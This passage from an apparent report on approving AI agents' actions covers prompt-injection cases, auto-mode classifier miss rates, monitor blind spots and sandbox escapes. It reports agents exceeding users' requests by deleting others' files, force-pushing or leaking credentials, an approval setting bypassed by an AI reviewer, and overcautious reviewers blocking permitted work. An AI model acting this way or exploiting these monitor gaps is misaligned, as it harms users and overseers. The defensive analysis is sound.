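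Claude Code always sends the decision to the user when one of the user's rules requires a prompt or when an outside tool is labeled as needing the user's own answer.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This limits how often a hijacked agent can try again. If nobody is available to respond in an unattended session, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

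Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude thinks it no longer applies. However, Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

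### Chrome's Critic

Google Chrome has an agent that can shop and fill in forms for the user. The model that plans its actions must read web pages, so a malicious page can mislead it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each planned action against the user's goal. The Critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. If a user asks for a T-shirt and a page misleads the planner into proposing a visit to the user's bank, the Critic can identify the visit as unrelated to the request without reading the text that misled the planner.

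If the Critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it returns control to the user. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planner, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job than planning.

Google has kept this design. Berschadski (2026) describes it in the same terms in *Future Mode Part 2* and says Chrome still requires a person's explicit approval for high-stakes steps such as submitting a financial transaction. The Critic therefore supplements human approval, whereas auto mode replaces that approval for most actions. Neither account reports how often the Critic is wrong.

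### Flagged sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

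Unlike the controlled study, this comparison involves people doing their own work. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode end in serious harm and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions because they flag more harmless activity there, the share is 2.4%, although auto mode has prevented nothing. The comparison could also understate auto mode's benefit. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the numbers needed to tell.

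Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse. They may also have left auto mode running longer, which would have given it more chances to do harm. Some "manual" sessions probably included actions nobody reviewed, because many users had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. The gap is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much the classifier contributed.

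A staged test provides more evidence about the classifier but less about ordinary use. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

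Trusted software can check much of that added context, so the result fits the case for independent displays. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. A determined attacker who studied the new version might also succeed more often than attacks prepared in advance do.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on versions available in July 2026.

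| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help, so their reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The better evidence for automated review comes from OpenAI's product, where the reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

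### Permission that nobody stated

Anthropic acknowledged in its original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous, and its own tests confirmed this. The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
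|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions and an older classifier model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without mentioning a force-push.

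Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user was entitled to delete only their own files but hadn't said so. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved.

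Yang and colleagues recorded the agents' actions and had each product's reviewer judge them twice, first with the original request and then with an added sentence listing the files, jobs or services the agent could change.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
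| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

With the original requests, h was at least as high as q for all three reviewers, so they filtered out nothing. This is unsurprising, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that was not in the request or the tool outputs. The test deliberately used ambiguous requests, so these are not general miss rates.

A more capable reviewer didn't solve the problem. Stronger models from the same companies missed slightly more forbidden actions in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage and the product treats a missing answer as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

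A person has an advantage here because the user who asked for the cleanup knows whose files they meant. They could refuse if the prompt showed the owner and they read it. Writing the limits down may work better. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with a sentence stating the limits, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, those sentences came from the test's answer key, and real users would probably leave some limits out.

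Even a clear rule can fail if the reviewer sees too little. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner may appear only in an earlier tool output. In a common test procedure with the rules stated, nine models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't see tool outputs and 4% when they could. Anthropic knew about this drawback of withholding tool outputs and accepted it to protect against prompt injection.

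Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, found a similar weakness when commands hid their effects. In their tests inside Claude Code, 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with the built-in review, compared with 6.9% with Caper's record of observed effects. Both the agent and the reviewing model came from companies other than Anthropic, so the tests compare the two designs, not Anthropic's models.

Trusted software can fix this in both cases by collecting the missing fact and passing it on without the surrounding text. Claude Code already does this in places. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. Companies can attach similar notes to the results of other tools.

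### Mistakes the agent and its reviewer share

Withholding the agent's explanations stops it from persuading the reviewer, but doesn't help if both models misjudge the action in the same way. In Claude Code, the agent and reviewer are normally both Claude models, and Google built both Chrome's planner and its Critic with Gemini. If a Claude agent mistakes a folder for temporary storage, a Claude reviewer might make the same mistake.

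*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found in two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both, and by 37–46% when different models did. The overlap covers only problems the reviewers found, so it's only indirect evidence about what they both missed.

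*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured errors more directly by having 15 models judge the same claims. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each misjudge one dangerous action in five. Both would be wrong about one action in 25 if their errors were unrelated, and about two in 25 with a correlation of 0.25. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but didn't shrink their shared blind spot. According to the study, errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, as happens in auto mode.

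Errors that both models tend to make probably matter most when the agent makes an honest mistake. A hijacked agent is following someone else's instructions, and a reviewer that hasn't read them has no particular reason to make the same choice.

### Control over the reviewer

Michael and Roesner are more concerned about how little users can see or control. They argue that commercial agents tend to offer a choice between constant prompts and an AI reviewer with little transparency. Their main example is the Claude chatbot, which they connected to an email account. They set draft creation to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and a log entry marked the request as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026, and found no way to turn this behavior off without revoking access to the tool.

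An unsent draft does little harm. But anyone who selects "Needs approval" expects to be the approver, and Michael and Roesner concluded that a model was approving actions instead, without the user being told.

Users of Claude Code can switch its auto mode on and off, print and edit the rules of the classifier that approves actions, and require a prompt for particular commands. This gives considerable control to anyone who learns the settings. Transparency is weaker. Claude Code lists recently denied actions, which helps users correct unnecessary blocks, but a wrongly approved action simply runs. The rules are also written in ordinary language, so even a user who has read them can't be sure how the classifier will apply them.

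### Compared with which person?

Anthropic replies to such criticism that the reviewer should be compared with people as they actually behave. A reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

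The payment example shows roughly how much the choice of comparison matters. The last two columns show the gate's value in euros per request if one request in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is harmful.

| Approver | q | h | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People interrupted while coding | 0.97 | 0.86 | 12 | −0.1 |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 0.94 | 0.40 | 57 | 3 |
| Claude Code's classifier in Anthropic's tests | 0.996 | 0.17 | 83 | 8 |
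| The same product's classifier on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 0.58 | 0.67 | 12 | −18 |
| The same, with the limits stated | 0.98 | 0.08 | 91 | 8 |

Each row except the last two comes from a different set of requests, so the table isn't a ranking. But the classifier does as badly on ambiguous requests as distracted people do on dangerous commands, and worse if harmful requests are rare. When the user has stated what the agent may do, the classifier looks better than any group of people in the table. The human figures also depend on the prompts people were given, so better displays might improve them.

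A company can use both by having a person review only the requests that a classifier blocks. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, then at the rates in Anthropic's tests, the classifier would block 83 harmful requests and about 400 harmless ones. The person would see fewer than 500 prompts, about one in six of them harmful, instead of 100,000 with one in 1,000 harmful. They would have far more time for each, though in Yan's study a higher share of bad requests didn't by itself make people more careful. The other 17 harmful requests would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

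## What limits the damage without asking anyone?

Every approver described so far, human or AI, lets some harmful requests through. A company can also reduce the number of requests that need a judgement, or limit the damage from a wrong one. It can restrict what the agent can reach, let the user's own actions grant access, use rules to block forbidden data flows, or make actions reversible.

### Restricting what the agent can reach

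Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant only sorts mail and files invoices, and the bookkeeper makes all payments by hand. The company can then remove the assistant's access to the bank account. A malicious invoice could still hijack the assistant and make it try to send 4,800 euros to a stranger, but the assistant would have no payment tool to use. The bookkeeper would see no confirmation prompt, so they couldn't approve the payment by mistake.

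This is the "block everything" option from the earlier formula, applied to one kind of action. Blocking lost 50 euros of value there for each harmless payment it stopped. An assistant whose job doesn't include payments has no harmless payments to lose, so B is zero and no gate can do better than blocking.

If the assistant pays invoices, the company can give it a narrow credential. The bank might let it pay only suppliers whose account numbers the bookkeeper has confirmed, up to 1,000 euros per payment and 5,000 a month. The 480 euros for the printing firm would go through without a prompt, and the bank would refuse a payment to the stranger. An adversary could still make the assistant overpay a real supplier, but only up to the limit, and the company could probably get the money back. The bookkeeper still has to decide which suppliers to approve, but that takes one phone call per supplier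 instead of one decision per payment.

Security engineers call this principle least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) attributes the classic definition to Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. The principle is difficult to apply to agents because their job keeps changing, and an action that is legitimate in one task can be excessive in the next.

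*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much limiting an agent's permissions reduces exposure, using invented office tasks from six departments and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure it would have with all 15. Adding a small model that predicted the necessary permissions from each task description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

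However, about 21% of the test tasks then lacked a permission they needed, roughly twice the 10% limit Noyan had set for real use. Such a task either fails or leads to a request for more access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that users are likely to approve broad increases in access just to make progress, so these requests can bring back the confirmation problem. The company also has to trust the small model, which will grant too much access if an adversary can influence the task description.

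Coding agents need too many permissions to list, so their makers often use a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent read files but write only in its workspace, with no network access by default. The agent runs mostly uninterrupted within these limits, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with network access could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

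A password or key is safest outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent holds only a limited credential for submitting code. Separate software checks that the code is going to the permitted branch of the project and only then adds the real credential.

A sandbox can also stop harm that no approver would recognise. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic employee received what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and gave Claude Code the attached instructions. In 24 of 25 repetitions, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. An AI reviewer comparing the action with the user's request would have found a match, because the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking the address or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the transfer regardless of who supplied the instructions.

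A sandbox enforces only the rules it is given. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs to contact Anthropic's own service, so its sandbox allowed that destination. An outside researcher reported a case in which files from a user's folder ended up in somebody else's account on the same service. The sandbox had worked as designed, but the rule was too broad. The software now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

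The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that didn't suit the work in 41 of their 290 reports. Some blocked tests or builds, and the product then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to switch the sandbox off. Isolation can also make the agent harder for its owner to monitor. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one.

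Someone still has to decide on exceptions. Anthropic argues that office workers who can't read shell commands shouldn't make those decisions, and recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary for them.

### Letting the user's own action grant access

A person who opens a photo in an editing program has already decided to let the program read it, so a permission prompt would add nothing. An operating system can treat the choice of file as the permission. The program requests a file dialog, the system draws it, and the user picks a file. The program then gets access to only that file.

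This idea comes from capability-based security, which Noyan traces to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. A capability is a token that identifies something, such as a file, and gives its holder the right to use it. Programs can't forge these tokens, so they can use only what they have been given tokens for. EROS, the operating system with the small trusted window system, works this way.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the file dialog's approach to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. In this design, a photo app leaves a space on its screen where trusted software draws the camera button. The button works only if it is fully visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slip it under a finger that is about to tap something else. Apps can't simulate a tap either. When the user taps the button,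 the trusted software takes one picture and passes it to the app.

The user makes no extra decision, and the permission lasts only as long as the user's action requires. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that only five needed permanent access to any of these resources. They also reviewed browser security flaws involving access to such resources and found that the design would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.

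App makers lose some freedom to design their own buttons, and users have to trust the operating system and the software that draws the buttons. Users can still tap for the wrong reason, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of a noughts and crosses game whose noughts are really buttons that share the player's location. Users also have to recognise which app is asking.

The design fits AI agents less well because it depends on the user specifying the access through an action at the moment it happens. Roesner and colleagues found it harder to keep permissions narrow for access that happens later, such as a scheduled backup, and almost everything an agent does happens later. The bookkeeper who types "pay the printing firm" doesn't specify an account number, and having to enter one would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, which is also the problem with "what you enter is what you sign".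 Michael and Roesner add that designers can't prepare a button for each action an agent might take, because the range of actions is arbitrary.

The method still works for resources the user can select at the start. Claude Cowork can reach only the folder that the user chooses, and the software can make that folder read-only or prevent deletions. Folder access is much broader than access to one file for one action, and it can last longer than the user expects. Michael and Roesner found no setting for revoking a Cowork session's access to a folder, and old sessions kept their permissions when reopened.

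Selecting a file also doesn't control what happens to its contents. Roesner and colleagues explicitly set that problem aside and suggested information-flow control as a possible remedy.

### Blocking forbidden flows of data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves. Software outside the AI model then uses the labels to decide whether an action may go ahead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two labels for each piece of data. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. If an agent creates data z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

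z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers of z = readers of x ∩ readers of y

Take the user who asked an agent to send summary totals, but not the raw invoice rows, to an auditor. The labels might look like this:

| Data | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | The user |
| Raw invoice rows | No | The user |
| The supplier's note with hidden instructions | No | The user and the supplier |
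| report.csv, which the agent made from the rows after reading the note | No | The user |

Before each action that matters, the software checks two rules. An agent may act without approval if it has read nothing untrusted before deciding and the action's important details, such as an account number, come from trusted sources. It may also send data without approval if every recipient is allowed to read it. The agent in this example has read the note, so the first rule fails. The auditor isn't on the list of readers for report.csv, so the second fails too. The software therefore blocks the email or asks the user, without having to recognise the hidden instructions.

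But the software would also stop a file of genuine totals, as would a monitor that checks only a file's origins. Someone who knows what the auditor is allowed to see has to decide whether to release either file.

If reading one email made all of an agent's later decisions untrusted, labels would cause constant interruptions. Some systems avoid this by hiding untrusted text behind placeholders. The agent can file "invoice 1" in the archive without reading it, or pass it to a separate model that extracts the date but can't use any tools. This works only when the next step doesn't depend on the text's contents, so it fails for a request such as "do what this email asks".

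Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, adds two features to FIDES, an earlier system of this kind. First, PRUDENTIA plans its work to avoid breaking the rules. Second, when it has to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to vouch for the text, which the software then treats as trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, the user vouches for the email once instead of approving ten actions.

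Kolluri and colleagues compared four designs on the *AgentDojo* tasks. They ran each design five times without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request in a successful run. The table shows the average total number of prompts over all completed tasks.

| Model and design | Prompts | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 72.3% | 35.1% |
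| GPT-5, labels only | 40.4 | 72.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 41.3 | 78.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5, PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, asks before every consequential action | 59.4 | 72.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 7.8 | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 61.4% | 42.5% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA cut prompts by 86% and completed somewhat more tasks. The user would have seen about one prompt per 11 completed tasks, instead of three per four. The older GPT-4o completed fewer tasks with PRUDENTIA than with ordinary prompts, so the design seems to need a model that can plan well around the rules.

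In a second test, agents commented or voted on web pages, which they could do without reading any untrusted text. PRUDENTIA never needed to prompt the user, and no attack on it succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website.

These results make information-flow control the most promising of the four approaches for reducing prompts without giving up protection against prompt injection. But the few remaining prompts matter more, because if a user vouches for an email containing a hidden instruction, the agent can act on that instruction without further approval. One wrong answer could then release ten harmful actions, much as ticking "allow similar" did in Kodathala and colleagues' experiment. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test how well people make this decision and left the prompt's design to future work, though they suggest showing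 where the data came from, which an adversary can't alter.

The design also doesn't protect against every kind of untrusted proposer. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the tools and the planning model, and distrust only outside data, so an agent that misunderstands its task or pursues its own goal can act freely as long as it has read nothing untrusted. Someone must also label the data correctly. According to Michael and Roesner, users of such systems can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. They think the burden on PRUDENTIA's users is still high, because users have to override the default rules again for each request.

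PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 4 to 6 cents, roughly four to ten times as much as with labels alone. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce this cost and expect it could fall considerably.

### Making actions reversible

If a company can undo an action, it can let the agent go ahead without asking. Suppose that, in the payment example, being able to undo a harmful action cuts the loss from 100,000 euros to 1,000, the cost of putting things right. With one harmful request in a thousand, the gate with the independent display was worth about 77.5 euros per request before this change. Now it loses about 1.7 euros per request, even if asking costs nothing, because it blocks useful work worth more than the harm it prevents. The company would do better to allow every request and repair the occasional harm.

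Much of the harm agents do to files cannot currently be undone. Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. Among the cases of confirmed harm and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

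Approval prompts often show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS, like Caper, therefore postpones the decision until after the command has run.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and shows it to the agent as if the real file had changed. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it. This approach, called staging, leaves the originals untouched until the user accepts the changes.

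YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and tells the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it notices a mistake. Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the user still had to review them.

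One of those three was a script that copied a program's source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but thought it was a normal part of the job. A user might think the same, so the final review is still a confirmation step, even though it displays the effects independently. The projects in this test also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a real project, the harmful deletion might be one entry in a list of hundreds.

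On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code asked for approval 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). These approval counts don't include the time a user would spend on the final review. YoloFS barely slows the computer, but the user has to trust the operating system and about 10,700 lines of additional code. It protects only files on that computer, so it can't undo changes to an online database or a customer's account.

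For actions that software can't undo, a delay can serve a similar purpose. A bank could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, during which the bookkeeper could cancel it. Honest suppliers would also have to wait a day. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, perhaps because the printing firm calls to ask about its money. In Zhong and colleagues' study, among the cases with a record of when users noticed the harm, users noticed immediately in 83% and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, they were unaware of it, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key.

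Neither staging nor delay helps once an outsider has read a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. Suppose the agent builds a program with a malicious component that tries to read the user's key for logging in to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show only the build command, "cargo build", and approving it would let the component read the key. YoloFS pauses the component, asks the user about that file, and denies access if nobody answers. The user has a good chance of judging this request correctly, since building a program rarely requires a personal login key.

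A company can replace a leaked key, but it can't make a leaked customer list secret again. If the agent doesn't need the list for its work, the company can keep it outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach it, so no one has to approve its use.

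## What do laws and standards require of an approval?

The law requires a person's approval for a few actions that can't be capped, undone or kept out of an agent's reach. Such a rule protects against an untrusted proposer only if it also controls what the person sees. European payment law requires the payer to authenticate most remote electronic payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which also contains the dynamic linking rule, requires the bank to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information shown to the payer throughout authentication. A bank that let the bookkeeper's assistant write the approval text would struggle to show that it had complied.

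Rules and guidance written for AI are more concerned with when people should be involved than with where their information comes from.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. An assistant that pays a small firm's invoices probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

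The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't generally require anyone to approve anything. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks and autonomy. A system that acts on its own while somebody watches with a stop button could therefore comply, if that is enough oversight for its risks.

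The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But this requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are presumably among the main uses of the technology.

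As with the Bybit signers, a second approver adds little if both approvers see only the same message, such as one saying the system is 98% sure of a match. If each compares the two photographs, they have a fair chance of catching a mistake. "Separately verified" suggests that each should check evidence like the photographs, but Article 14 doesn't specify what the two people must see.

Article 14 makes the maker responsible for the display. The maker must provide "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. But the maker doesn't have to separate the system's own account of its actions from facts that other software computes. An interface that showed only the AI's explanation might fail the general test of effective oversight, but a regulator or court would have to decide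 that without a specific rule.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing approval fatigue in its provision on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Makers must enable the people in charge to "remain aware" of this tendency. Awareness seems a weak remedy, because the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of incidents with agents weren't more careful than the others.

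Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply to some systems. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. The Commission can also limit the oversight requirements for some AI in products if existing product law protects people at least as well.

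The delay leaves time to fill the gap. Under the amending law, the Commission must request technical standards for the high-risk requirements without undue delay. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on applying those requirements. Either the standards or the guidelines could state that an approver must see the action itself, computed by software that the AI system can't influence.

### Two standards for the channel

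Security standards have dealt with the approver's screen for much longer than AI law has. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies. The catalogue's control SC-11 covers trusted paths. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating product security, has a similar requirement, FTP_TRP.1.

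| | SC-11 | SC-11(1), an optional addition | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the communication | The user | The system | The user, the trusted software or both, as the specification's author chooses |
| What it covers | Login, and any other functions the agency names | Functions the agency names | Login or other services, as the author chooses |
| What protects the user | Physical or logical isolation | The user can't mistake the path for any other | A separate path, with both ends identified and the data protected |

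The first two columns repeat the distinction between classes B2 and B3 in the Defense Department's criteria from the 1980s. Confirmation prompts need the B3 kind of path, so SC-11 isn't enough without the addition. To meet the addition, NIST suggests either showing the prompt in an area of the screen that other applications can't access or giving it an identifier that nobody can fake.

Neither standard requires a person to approve anything, and both leave many decisions to whoever applies them. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems don't include SC-11, so an agency that wants it has to add it. Another control in the same catalogue lets an agency require two people to authorise a sensitive command, but SC-11 doesn't list it as a related control. An agency could therefore require two approvals and show both people a screen that any program can draw on.

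Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes a product's security specification chooses which actions the trusted path covers. A product can therefore pass its evaluation with a trusted path for login and none for approvals. Buyers can't learn what the path covers from the certificate alone, so they need to read the specification.

A larger limitation is that both standards protect the channel but not the content. The Common Criteria warn that without a trusted path, untrusted programs can display false information that leads a user into a security breach. But trusted software could still deliver a sentence the agent wrote, such as "Apply the recommended editor settings", unaltered over a perfect trusted path. Closing this gap would also require something like the first two conditions in Weng's Consent Integrity, which cover how software computes the display and which facts it includes.

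### Government guidance on AI agents

NIST is considering how its advice on identity and access should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on this in February and invited comments. The paper is a list of questions and sets no requirements. Several of the questions are about approvals, such as how to link an agent's identity to a person's for "human-in-the-loop" authorisations, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

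Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions". An agent's stated intent is useful, but an approver can't rely on it if somebody has hijacked the agent. They don't ask who should produce the approver's display or mention approval fatigue. They propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would support labels like PRUDENTIA's. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

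The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments. It now invites feedback on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence". US agencies therefore have detailed guidance on trusted paths, but this project has not yet given them any on what an agent's approval prompt should show.

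Singapore has gone further on when to ask for approval. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a non-binding framework for AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), says organisations should make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the authority updated the framework on 20 May with new practices and case studies, some of which concern automation bias.

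The framework also allows for the fact that people can't review everything. According to Blockport's news report *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, it recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. It lists alert fatigue as a risk and suggests auditing oversight by measuring, for example, how often people override the agent. These recommendations match the evidence on fatigue fairly well. They cover when to ask for approval and how to monitor the answers, but not who writes the request.

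Override rates are easy to collect, but when harmful requests are rare, they are a poor measure of how well approvers catch them. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. An approver who refuses 3% of requests at random has an override rate of 3.0%. An approver who refuses every harmful request and 3% of harmless ones has a rate of 3.1%. An auditor could hardly tell the two apart, although the first is useless and the second is nearly ideal. A rate close to zero is a warning sign, but a higher rate doesn't show that approvers are catching harmful requests. To find out how many harmful requests get through, a company could mix known bad requests in with the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many of the bad ones are refused.

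### What an approval proves after a loss

Once 4,800 euros have gone to a stranger, the company and its bank will want to know whether the bookkeeper approved the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that somebody used the code-generating device isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

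The bank usually has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though a customer who was grossly negligent may have to bear the loss. These rules mainly protect consumers. A business can agree with its bank to waive several of them, including the one about proof, so the bookkeeper's company should check its contract.

The Agent Payments Protocol, Google's design for purchases by AI agents, produces evidence of authorisation in advance, in the form of mandates. A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised, either a particular purchase or limits within which the agent may buy things later. Judging whether a purchase was authorised by the signed mandate often gives the same answer as judging it by the law's idea of consent, but not always.

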